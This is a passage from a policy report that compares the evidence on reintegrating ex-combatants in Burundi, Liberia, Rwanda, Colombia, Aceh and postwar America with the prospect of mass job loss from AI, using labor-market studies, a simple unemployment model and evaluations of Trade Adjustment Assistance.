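| Burundi | 26,000 by 2008 | Under 1% | 18 months' pay, then goods | Very poor, mostly farming | One region's year-long delay | Poverty 20–35 points lower, but village gains faded |
| Liberia (farm trial) | 640 offered places | Negligible | Up to four months' training, then supplies | Poor, with free land | Lottery | 18% fewer hours of illegal work |
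| Rwanda | Over 70,000 in two decades | 1–2% | Two grants, then more help for those who struggled | Growing 7.4% a year | Monitoring surveys | Over 77% economically active, almost two-thirds accepted |
| Colombia | About 73,000 | 0.3% | Schooling, allowance and caseworker for years | Middle-income, with fighting nearby | Survey matched to police records | About 20% of the earlier group back in crime |
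| United States | 8.5 million drew the allowance | Equal to a sixth, in one year | Up to a year's allowance and four years' schooling | Postwar boom | Census and birth-date comparisons | Unemployment under 4%, mostly for other reasons |

The results are in different units, so ranking the countries makes little sense. With six cases and seven candidate explanations, several explanations will fit the results equally well, so the table can't show which is right. Rwanda, for example, had a growing economy, a disciplined state, long-term support and peace at home all at once, and its success could be due to any of them. Comparisons within a country are more informative because everyone there faced the same economy and government. The modern programs are also a weak guide to anything on the American scale, because none of them released more than about 4 percent of a workforce.

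Morel and Lulseged (2025) were also cautious in *Reintegrating Former Members of Nonstate Armed Groups*, a review for Innovations for Poverty Action that covers mainly experiments and natural experiments. They concluded that the evidence is not yet good enough to support strong policy recommendations. Most of that evidence comes from low-income countries, often in sub-Saharan Africa.

### What a program finds when it opens

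A growing economy is the most obvious candidate for what the successful cases shared. The United States absorbed its veterans mainly because consumers were spending and factories were hiring, and Rwanda's newly trained masons entered a building boom. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, newly trained carpenters found no customers. But Black veterans in the American South benefited much less from the US boom than white veterans did.

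A weak economy doesn't rule out progress either. Burundi's package cut poverty in one of the poorest countries in the world, and Liberia's trainees could farm because land was free. Morel and Lulseged report that ex-combatants in Liberia and Colombia named poverty and unemployment among the main reasons they might return to fighting. But in the Colombian police records, worsening economic prospects made little difference to who was arrested. The economy probably affects how many people find work much more than which of them turn to crime.

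Safety is harder to test, because in most of the cases the war had largely ended before the main support arrived. In Colombia, where the war was still going on, ex-combatants in dangerous places were less likely to complete the program, though threats hardly affected recidivism. *Either with us or against us* (2026) documents selective violence against demobilized rebels when rebel groups split. In *Timing Matters*, a study of UN peacekeeping missions and conflicts between 1989 and 2019, Gong and Cho found that fighting between non-state groups was more likely where missions had DDR programs, but less so if the program started early.

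The programs did not necessarily cause the fighting. The UN is more likely to run one where there are several armed groups, which is also where fighting between groups occurs. The result for early programs has a similar weakness, since it is easier to start quickly in a calmer country.

The evidence on education is mixed. In Sierra Leone, fighters with more education had more trouble with work and politics, while in Colombia, ex-combatants who finished high school were less likely to return to crime. In the United States, college benefits helped veterans from better-off families most. One possible explanation is that people with some schooling do well in programs that offer more of it but badly in those that offer something like six months of masonry training. Nobody has tested this directly.

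How rank related to reintegration is even less certain. According to Morel and Lulseged, the program in Sierra Leone was ineffective at fully reintegrating higher-ranking and ideologically motivated fighters, but that finding comes from a single survey. Burundi's program paid senior fighters more, so comparing ranks there would not separate the effect of rank from the effect of money.

Altier (2021), who drew on DDR research to improve programs for violent extremists, argues that studies in that field often overlook the wider community and political environment. An evaluator who compares only the people inside one program can't see how conditions in the surrounding country affected the results.

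### Family and neighbors

In three countries, reintegration tended to go better where family and community ties were stronger. Some of these ties exist before a program starts, but a program can also influence them. In Colombia, ex-combatants with children or strong family ties were less likely to return to crime. In Sierra Leone, people from abusive units had more trouble at home, and in Burundi, returns went better where local leaders had prepared for them. Some of this is probably selection, since steadier people may both keep closer ties and stay out of trouble.

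Liberia is the main exception. The farm program there reduced illegal mining but barely changed the men's friendships or their part in village affairs. So a program can change how people earn a living without first changing whom they know.

Morel and Lulseged describe two randomized trials in which programs made neighbors more accepting. In northeastern Nigeria, people who heard recorded messages from religious leaders became more willing to take back former members of Boko Haram, the Islamist armed group. In Sierra Leone, about ten years after the war, community forums brought victims and perpetrators together to talk about what had happened. The forums increased forgiveness and participation in community groups, but they also increased depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress.

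### What a program can change

Of the kinds of support, capital combined with training has the best evidence. In the Liberian trial, men who received the training but no animals spent no more time growing crops than men who were not offered the program. In Burundi, a package made up mostly of goods reduced poverty. Cash alone did less well in Monrovia, where the gains disappeared within a year. Business and farm loans to American veterans had little visible effect.

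Morel and Lulseged report a similar pattern in research on poor and fragile countries generally. Cash, assets and paid public work can raise employment and earnings. The evidence on vocational training is inconclusive, though results sometimes look better when programs combine it with other help. Most of these studies did not cover ex-combatants.

Programs nevertheless provide training more often than anything else. *Reintegration Around the World* (Kaplan 2024) counts 149 DDR programs in 54 countries between 1953 and 2020, using a broad definition that includes programs with only one of the usual stages. Of these programs, 47 percent offered vocational training and 30 percent offered help with employment. Both figures may be too low, because the records for some programs are incomplete.

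Nobody has run a trial among ex-combatants that compares training alone, capital alone and the two together. Morel and Lulseged recommend testing variations of this kind but warn that the trials would have to be very large. The reason is that the number of people needed rises with the square of the precision required:

people needed = a constant ÷ (difference to detect)²

If a trial needs 1,000 people to show that a program cuts poverty by ten points, it would need about 4,000 to show that one version is five points better than another. Few DDR programs have that many participants at one time and a government willing to assign them at random.

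The evidence for staged support over several years is weaker than its popularity suggests. Rwanda and Colombia both offered it and have fairly encouraging results, but people who stay in a program for years differ from those who drop out, so the support itself may not fully explain the results. Eight weeks of therapy in Monrovia still seemed to reduce crime ten years later. The more generous benefit that the United States offered veterans after 2009 led them to spend more time in college and, on average, lowered their pay for a while. Long support may still be right for the people in most difficulty, the group Rwanda used it for.

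The evidence for delivering on time is better. Gilligan and colleagues measured this in Burundi by comparing two regions that received the goods with one where they were late. In Kaplan's data, services came late or not at all in 33 programs. Evaluators formally assessed only 49 of the 149 programs, so the true number is probably higher.

A capable administration is important, but the reasoning here can be circular, because people tend to call an administration capable when its program has worked. Timely payment is at least a separate measure. Rwanda's first project paid almost everyone surveyed on time, whereas in Sierra Leone stipends came late and commanders sold places in the program. Competence is not enough by itself. American officials paid out billions of dollars while local offices in the South kept Black veterans off training programs. A program can choose a better contractor or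 ask an experienced agency to do the work, but it can't quickly build a competent state.

### Paying ex-combatants or paying their villages

The Indonesian province of Aceh provides one of the few statistical tests of the UN's advice to help communities as well as individual fighters. In August 2005 the separatist Free Aceh Movement made peace with the government after almost 30 years of conflict. The deal promised help to former fighters, civilian victims and pardoned political prisoners.

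Officials in Aceh first invited victims to submit proposals. According to Inside Indonesia's *The price of peace*, the new agency could not handle the volume and cancelled the scheme, which angered victims and ex-combatants. The agency then gave money to whole villages through a rural development program that had operated in the province since 1998. *Community-Based Reintegration in Aceh* (Barron, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009) evaluated this village funding.

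Between August 2006 and August 2007, 1,724 villages shared about $25 million. Each received between $6,700 and $19,000, depending on its population and how badly the war had affected the area. Villagers met to decide who counted as a victim and to vote on proposals. Most villages chose to hand out cash, though they could have built roads or meeting halls. Ex-combatants had separate programs, and the rules of this one were meant to exclude them.

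In choosing villages, officials favored sub-districts that had suffered more violence and had spent at least 60 percent of an earlier grant. Barron and colleagues reconstructed this rule, which correctly predicted whether a sub-district received the money in 207 of 225 cases. They then compared places with similar scores under the rule, and used its prediction in place of the actual decision so that unexplained exceptions would not distort the results.

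The material results were good. Village heads classed fewer people as poor, by 11 percentage points, and victims farmed nearly twice as much land. The researchers also asked whether people would accept ex-combatants as fellow villagers, members of local associations, community leaders, friends and relatives by marriage. The table shows the share who said yes to all five:

| Group | Villages without grants | Villages with grants | Simple gap | Gap after allowing for selection |
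|---|---|---|---|---|
| All villagers | 77% | 86% | 9 points higher | 8 points lower (could be chance) |
| Victims | 83% | 89% | 6 points higher | 18 points lower |
| Village heads | 80% | 87% | 7 points higher | 19 points lower |

Villages that were likely to get the grants were already more accepting. A comparison that adjusts for this suggests that the grants made people less welcoming, while a simple comparison suggests the opposite.

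The adjusted figures are too large to take literally, however. If 89 percent of victims in aided villages were accepting, and the grants had lowered the share by 18 points, then 107 percent would have been accepting without them. The estimate applies only to places where the rule decided who got money, so the figures need not add up exactly, but the true effect was probably smaller. For village heads, the margin of error puts the effect between about 5 and 33 points. The result for village heads held up when the researchers changed their method, but the result for victims did not always. Ex-combatants reported almost no trouble being accepted, whether or not their village received aid.

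Barron and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that ex-combatants received money intended for civilians. They did not take over the program, but 42 percent of people in their households received something, the same share as in other households, and any payment at all may have seemed unfair. The second is that ex-combatants were angry at not getting more, since their own payments were small and often late, and some misbehaved as a result. The third is that the grants made villagers less dependent on former rebels and readier to refuse their demands. In that case, lower acceptance could be healthy, because many people in Aceh thought the ex-rebels had too much influence. The data can't show which explanation is right, though Barron and colleagues think the evidence generally supports the first.

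Small Arms Survey's *The Limits of DDR* (2009) reports that three and a half years after the deal, the peace in Aceh was holding, but poor delivery of reintegration support was contributing to local violence. So paying ex-combatants directly was not an obvious success there either.

The Aceh study does not compare the two approaches directly, because ex-combatants had their own programs in addition to the village grants. How villagers used the money may matter more than who received it. Barron and colleagues contrast Aceh with a community program in Liberia that spent all its funds on public projects. In Liberia, relations within communities improved but material welfare improved little, the reverse of Aceh's results. Rwanda's shared public works also did more for relations than for lasting incomes.

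Private payments can benefit neighbors too. In Burundi, D'Aoust and colleagues found that other households gained while ex-combatants were spending their cash. On this evidence, direct payments are the better way to raise incomes quickly, and shared work is more promising for getting ex-combatants accepted. Giving civilians separate payments does not seem to win their goodwill, at least within a year. These conclusions come from only a few places, and a longer program might have done better.

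### When a whole group goes back to war

Most of the evidence so far concerns individuals, but a peace settlement can also collapse because an armed organization returns to war as a group. In Kaplan's data, 23 of the 149 programs, or about 15 percent, had significant re-recruitment into armed groups. Kaplan notes that there is no comparable figure yet for places without a program, so it is unclear whether that rate is high or low. Unevaluated programs may also have had re-recruitment that nobody recorded.

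A newer dataset, DDR-40, should make the question easier to study. Sharif introduced it in *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, February 2026). It covers 83 programs between 1980 and 2020, for a total of 407 program-years. It records up to 57 attributes of each program per year, including the size and type of the group, the budget, the time fighters spent in camps, and separate scores for progress on disarmament, demobilization and reintegration.

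DDR-40 also tracks whether governments carried out the rest of the peace agreement, such as amnesties, prisoner releases and reforms of the army, courts and elections. A group might go back to war because its members didn't receive the training and money they were promised, or because its leaders lost the political concessions for which they gave up their weapons. Researchers who look only at the reintegration program will tend to blame it in both cases. With yearly records, they can check which promise the government broke first.

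The article's main contribution is the data, and it shows how researchers can use them to explain why conflict recurs while a program is running. Sharif starts from the idea that DDR makes it less feasible to succeed in politics through violence. Even with better data, cause and effect will be difficult to separate. A government that expects a group to return to war may stop paying for its members' reintegration, which would make the missing money look like the cause of the war. The data also cover 57 attributes but only 83 programs, so the problem with the six cases remains in a milder form. The 407 program-years help less than they seem to, because successive years of the same program are usually much alike.

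### The predictors ranked

The predictors below are ranked by strength of evidence, not size of effect. The economy probably had the most influence on how many ex-combatants found work, but it ranks third because nobody can compare the same country under two different economies. Whether it belongs above family ties, which rank fourth, is debatable, since the evidence on family ties comes from tracking individuals but can't rule out selection.

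| Rank | Predictor | Can a program change it? | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital with training | Yes | Lottery in Liberia, delay in Burundi | No trial separates the two, and Burundi's village gains faded |
| 2 | Capable administration that delivers on time | Partly | Delay in Burundi, with supporting accounts from Sierra Leone, Rwanda and Aceh | The only near-experiment is one contract dispute |
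| 3 | Growing economy | No | United States after 1945, Rwanda, and Sierra Leone's lack of customers | Varies mainly between countries that differ in other ways |
| 4 | Family and community ties | A little | Colombian police records, surveys in Sierra Leone | Steadier people may have closer ties |
| 5 | Safety | Rarely | Lower completion in dangerous parts of Colombia | Threats made little difference to recidivism |
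| 6 | Support in stages over years | Yes | Rwanda and Colombia | People who stay in a program differ from those who leave |
| 7 | Education and rank | Schooling only | Fewer arrests among Colombian graduates | Education went with worse results in Sierra Leone, and rank has hardly been studied |

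## How mass job loss from AI resembles a demobilization, and how it differs

The economy probably did more than any program to get ex-combatants into work, so a lot depends on the labor market that displaced workers would face. In the United States it looks healthy by the usual measure. Official figures show that unemployment fell from 4.5 percent of the labor force (7.8 million people) in November 2025 to 4.0 percent (6.9 million) in November 2026 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. The labor force also shrank by a million over the year, about as much as unemployment fell, so the number of people with jobs barely changed (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). One bank economist attributes the smaller supply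 of workers to aging and immigration. As in 1946, the unemployment rate looks better partly because people have stopped looking for work.

### Jobs that nobody was hired for

The clearest shortfall is in office and professional work. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain some of it.

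To isolate the role of AI, economists usually rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could do or already does. Programmers and financial analysts rank high, and construction workers and care aides rank low. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and found no economy-wide displacement. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had not fallen behind, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations.

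That doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. Employment in the exposed group fell by 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations grew by 10 percent:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

About half of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. Most of the decline came from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The gap has widened since July 2025, when it was 15 percent and interest rates were long past their peak. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. They present their findings as descriptive, not as proof that AI is the cause.

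Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that a general hiring slowdown would look much the same. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers stop hiring for a year but lay nobody off. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, while the older groups stay the same size. This explains why the youngest workers would suffer most in any slowdown, but not why hiring slowed most in exposed occupations.

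The evidence on new graduates conflicts too. According to a Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), employment just after college fell by five percentage points among graduates in the most exposed subjects, and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but were not searching. Both papers could be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main figures cover graduates in all subjects, which would dilute a fall among the most exposed, and because a computer science graduate working in a café counts as employed.

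People who do lose a job seem to have trouble finding another. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because they are losing jobs faster. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, found a similar pattern. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 points among people with the steadiest work histories, but by only two points among those who had been unemployed more often. They found no gap this large in any previous recession. The Dallas Fed instead attributes the fall in employment among young workers to fewer of them moving straight into a job from outside the labor force.

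*Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) estimates that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI account for at most about a third of the overall fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. Less exposed workers account for about half, so even perfect retraining for people in exposed occupations would miss most of the problem. A review in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites research that casts further doubt on AI as the cause, including a study of data through 2024 that found more employment in exposed sectors.

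Evidence of layoffs has been harder to find. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI, although claims did rise among exposed college graduates, in the technology sector and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claims data would miss most graduates who never got a first job, because people generally need a work history to qualify. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms using AI intensively was not clearly different from employment at other firms.

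AI is probably reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has established by how much. Its effects on employment so far do not resemble the discharge of an army.

### How fast it could go

In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Office and administrative work would lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any occupational group. That is about 6,300 a month, or 0.4 percent of the group's jobs a year, so employers could probably make these cuts by not replacing people who retire.

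The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections can't be used to predict whether mass job loss is coming, because the agency assumes full employment in 2035 and technological progress in line with the past. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has before.

People who build AI disagree as well. Fairlie and Wu quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as warning in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says that AI has displaced fewer workers so far than he had expected. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". None of them has offered a track record of forecasting the labor market. A program designed around any one of these views would be badly wrong if another proved true.

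### No list and no discharge date

A demobilization has a date and a list of names, so officials know roughly how many people will arrive. In 1944, Congress had more than a year to prepare. Job loss from AI may happen gradually, with no single date to prepare for. American employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to tell anyone when they leave a job unfilled.

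Workers displaced by AI are also harder to identify than ex-combatants. A soldier can prove that he served, but a bookkeeper may not know whether her employer replaced her with software, moved the work abroad or lost customers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which assesses six bills, lists how to reliably attribute layoffs to AI as an open question.

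Officials in a rich country could identify who needs help more easily than Sierra Leone's commission could, because they already hold tax and payroll records showing what most people earned and for whom. They could offer help to anyone whose earnings had dropped sharply, without requiring proof that AI was responsible. The same records would provide the baseline data that evaluators of DDR programs have usually lacked. But the records would miss young people who have never earned a salary.

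### A different kind of person, with more to lose

Most ex-combatants were young men with little schooling and low earnings. The workers most exposed to AI are nearly the opposite. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) finds that they are more likely than other workers to be older, female, well educated and highly paid. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, also finds that they are better paid and less likely to be unemployed, but that they are split almost evenly between men and women.

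The workers hurt by AI so far are mostly young people at the start of their careers, who resemble the younger GI Bill veterans and might benefit from more education. If AI starts to replace experienced staff, the people looking for work will be in their forties and fifties, and older veterans seem to have gained much less from the GI Bill.

Ex-combatants and displaced workers also differ in what they give up. Most ex-rebels in Burundi preferred civilian life to fighting even where their goods were late, so a cow or a kiosk could be an improvement. An insurance analyst on a good salary is unlikely to feel the same about a six-month course and a job as a care aide. Displaced workers usually have more savings than ex-combatants, which gives them time to look for work, but they may also have a mortgage based on their old salary.

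### Colleagues and neighbors

Soldiers lose their rank, routine and friends when they demobilize, and a person who loses a long-held job can lose much the same. The best-known account is *Marienthal*, by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, who studied an Austrian village in the early 1930s after its textile mill closed, putting most families out of work. People had far more free time but did less with it. Library borrowing fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging for loans, and men walked more slowly and lost track of their day. Almost everyone was in the same position, but being no worse off than their neighbors did not comfort them.

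Ties between former colleagues are much less worrying than ties between former combatants, because colleagues are more likely to pass on news of a vacancy than to draw each other into crime. In Colombia, male ex-combatants committed more crime when others from their old unit did. *People I Know* (Cingano and Rosolia, 2012) followed Italian workers whose firms had closed and found that they got new jobs sooner when more of their former coworkers were employed. A program for displaced workers should therefore help them stay in touch, whereas many DDR programs tried to loosen ties between ex-combatants. But these networks help least when a whole occupation is shrinking, because the former colleagues are out of work too.

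Displaced workers also have no record of violence for their neighbors to forgive. Programs for them don't need disarmament, amnesties, reconciliation meetings or checks on who really fought, which account for much of the difficulty of DDR.

Displaced workers are not a security threat, and governments should not manage them as one. Job loss can increase crime, but very few laid-off workers commit crimes. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) found that being laid off raised the chance of criminal prosecution by about 23 percent, and that ordinary unemployment insurance offset the increase while it lasted. The worst harm usually falls on the workers themselves. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that among Pennsylvania men who had held their jobs for a long time, death rates were 50 to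 100 percent higher in the year after they lost them.

Treating displaced workers as a security threat would also send money to the wrong people. DDR programs give priority to those who could restart a war, which is why unarmed fighters and women often got nothing. By the same logic, a 55-year-old payroll clerk would come last because she is unlikely to riot.

### What bargaining power they would have

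Armed groups could refuse to sign a peace agreement unless it promised benefits for their members. American veterans couldn't make that threat, but there were about 15 million of them, they had just won World War II, and the American Legion was already organized to lobby for them.

People whose work has disappeared have much less to bargain with, because a strike is useless once an employer no longer needs the strikers. They might also want different things, with some asking for their old jobs to be protected and others for retraining or just money. Graduates who never found a first job don't even have a former workplace in common. Both groups can still vote, and educated, well-paid people tend to vote and donate more than others, so politicians may listen to displaced lawyers and programmers sooner than they listened to factory workers. Call center staff might not have that advantage.

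Workers have more bargaining power before they are displaced. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters, whom the studios still needed, went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. Fighters could likewise win promises while they still held their weapons, but had little means of enforcing them once they had disarmed. This is a reason to settle the terms of any support early, while it is still unclear who will need it.

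### How many people an economy can absorb

The most important difference may be in the supply of new jobs. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a certain number of people lose their jobs every month, and that a fixed share of those who are out of work find a new job each month. Then

monthly change in unemployment = job losses − job-finding rate × number unemployed

Unemployment stops rising when as many people find work as lose it, which happens when

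number unemployed = monthly job losses ÷ monthly job-finding rate

If AI displaces 400,000 people a month and a quarter of those out of work find jobs each month, the number out of work settles at 400,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 million. If layoffs stay the same but only a tenth find jobs each month, it settles at 4 million, because the average person is out of work for ten months instead of four.

| Months after the losses begin | Out of work if 25% find jobs each month | Out of work if 10% find jobs each month |
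|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 million | 1.1 million |
| 6 | 1.3 million | 1.9 million |
| 12 | 1.5 million | 2.9 million |
| 24 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Eventually | 1.6 million | 4.0 million |

The two cases look almost identical after three months, so early unemployment figures are a poor guide to which one a country is in. The time people take to find work would be a better guide. Added to the 6.9 million people unemployed in November 2026, the extra 1.6 million would raise the unemployment rate from 4.0 to about 4.9 percent, and the extra 4 million would raise it to about 6.3 percent.

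The loss of 400,000 jobs a month is an assumption, not a forecast. It would amount to 4.8 million jobs a year, or nearly 3 percent of American jobs, and is more than 60 times the net monthly decline in office jobs that the BLS projects. In the model, unemployment can also rise without extra layoffs if people take longer to find work, which is what Kaymak and the Richmond researchers have seen. According to the Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index continues to climb* (2026), the hiring rate in June was already 8 percent below its pre-pandemic level, although it had risen a little over the year. If the job-finding rate fell by the same proportion, unemployment would settle about 9 percent higher with the same number of job losses.

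In the year to June 1946 the American armed forces shrank by about 760,000 people a month, almost twice the rate in the example. Yet average unemployment rose by only 1.3 million, because postwar demand was strong and many people left the labor force. Factories had to hire people to make the cars and refrigerators that families wanted. If AI can do much of the extra work, a rise in spending will create fewer jobs, and the job-finding rate could stay low even while the economy grows quickly. Workers may also retrain for jobs that AI then takes over, a risk that countries demobilizing their armies did not face.

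That may not happen for a long time in manual work or work that requires a human presence. The BLS expects services for elderly and disabled people to add 625,400 jobs by 2035, and employment outside white-collar work has grown strongly since 2023. So there will probably be vacancies, at least for some years, but many will pay much less than the lost jobs. The model doesn't capture this drop in pay because it treats every new job as equally good. It also assumes that the job-finding rate stays constant, which is optimistic if more people are competing for each opening.

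### Why training can't help if the number of jobs is fixed

Suppose that 4 million people are out of work and employers make 400,000 hires a month, so 10 percent find a job each month. A government then trains a million of them, and employers become twice as likely to hire a trained person as an untrained one. If employers still make only 400,000 hires, the monthly job-finding rate is 16 percent for trained people and 8 percent for everyone else:

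1 million × 16% + 3 million × 8% = 160,000 + 240,000 = 400,000

The trained group finds an extra 60,000 jobs a month, and the other three million people find 60,000 fewer, so the program adds no jobs overall. An evaluator who compared the two groups would see a gap of eight points and credit the program with 80,000 jobs a month. Assigning training places by lottery would not reveal this crowding out, because the evaluator would still be comparing the same two groups.

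A French experiment solved this problem with two lotteries. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a program in which private agencies helped young graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months to find work. The first lottery decided whether none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job-seekers in each of 235 employment office areas would be offered help. The second chose who in each area received the offers. The researchers could then compare people who got no offer in areas where others did with people in areas where nobody did.

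Eight months later, the people offered help with job search were more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. But this came partly at the expense of those others, who did worse than similar people in areas without the program. The losses were greater where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with other educated workers, which is roughly the situation AI might create. The gains had also faded within about a year. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the program had very little net benefit, although their estimates of the losses to others are imprecise. The program didn't offer training, but trained applicants can take jobs from untrained ones in the same way.

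The number of jobs can grow over several years, and employers may create more posts when they can easily find good people to fill them. Training can raise total employment where there are vacancies that nobody nearby can fill, as when hospitals can't find enough nurses. In a deep slump, training mostly changes who gets hired and won't bring unemployment down, but it can still be worthwhile if it helps the people who have been out of work longest.

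This is an argument for creating jobs directly. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to prioritize full employment over cash payments for lost work, and to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to fund jobs in caregiving, education and public services. In the model, an extra 100,000 hires a month would lower unemployment no matter who got the jobs.

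### The losses that last

Even displaced workers who find a job quickly tend to earn less for many years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms. Several years later, the workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. This is partly because experience at one firm is often worth little to another, and people who had risen to a good position start again lower down.

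How much workers lose also depends on the unemployment rate when they are laid off. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimates that losing an established job in a mass layoff cost American men 1.4 years of previous earnings over their lifetimes if national unemployment was below 6 percent, but 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. If AI displaced people faster than the economy could absorb them, more people would be displaced, and each would probably lose more than a person displaced today.

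The damage may be easier to repair for young people. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the gap closed within about ten years. They caught up partly by moving to better employers as the economy recovered. Someone whose occupation is permanently shrinking might not have that chance.

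The closest American precedent for a permanent loss of jobs is the surge of Chinese imports after 1990, usually called the China shock. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated that it eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That averages at most about 17,000 a month, far fewer than the 400,000 in the model, but the losses fell heavily on particular towns, such as those that made furniture or clothing.

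Most workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports didn't move to other industries or places, although economists had expected them to. The growth of those imports leveled off around 2010, but in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in 2019 the hardest-hit areas still had lower incomes and a smaller share of adults in work. When a factory closes, local shops lose customers and houses lose value, which makes it harder for homeowners to sell and leave.

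*Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, finds that employment grew again after 2010 in areas that had lost factory jobs. The new jobs were mainly in lower-paid services and went mostly to people who had never worked in the factories, including immigrants and young people. Local employment figures would therefore show a recovery, although few of the original workers shared in it.

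Job losses from AI could be spread more evenly, because almost every city has office work, though the rise in California's unemployment claims suggests that technology hubs would lose jobs first. College graduates also move for work more readily than factory workers do. But moving to Denver would help a San Francisco programmer only if companies there were still hiring programmers.

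## Which program failures would recur, and what current proposals do about them

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962, US workers who lost their jobs to imports could get free training, extra months of unemployment pay and money to move. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and only workers approved before then still get help. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026) reviews TAA's record for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. Researchers have evaluated the program several times, so it offers a way to check whether six common failures of DDR programs would recur among displaced workers.

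### Training without a job at the end

In Liberia, training alone did not seem to get men farming, and newly trained carpenters in Sierra Leone often had no tools or customers. The American evidence is more mixed.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but not TAA. Four years later, the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they hadn't made up the pay they lost while training. According to Leibenluft, the evaluators estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. The conservative Heritage Foundation used the evaluation in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* to argue that Congress should let the program expire.

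The people in the study lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, though, so those who trained for two or three years came back to the job market during a severe recession. Many in the comparison group may have found work before it began.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, dealt with selection better by using a quirk of the Labor Department's procedures. The department assigned each group of applicants to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more applications than others. Two similar groups from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help. The effect of approval is roughly

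effect = gap in average earnings ÷ gap in approval rates

In records of about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that trainees gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied, but after ten years they were still about $50,000 ahead in total. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. An example with invented inputs shows how comparing investigators can produce such an estimate. If a lenient investigator approves 80 percent of workers and a strict one 60 percent, and the lenient investigator's workers earn $10,000 more per person over ten years, then approval is worth $10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $50,000.

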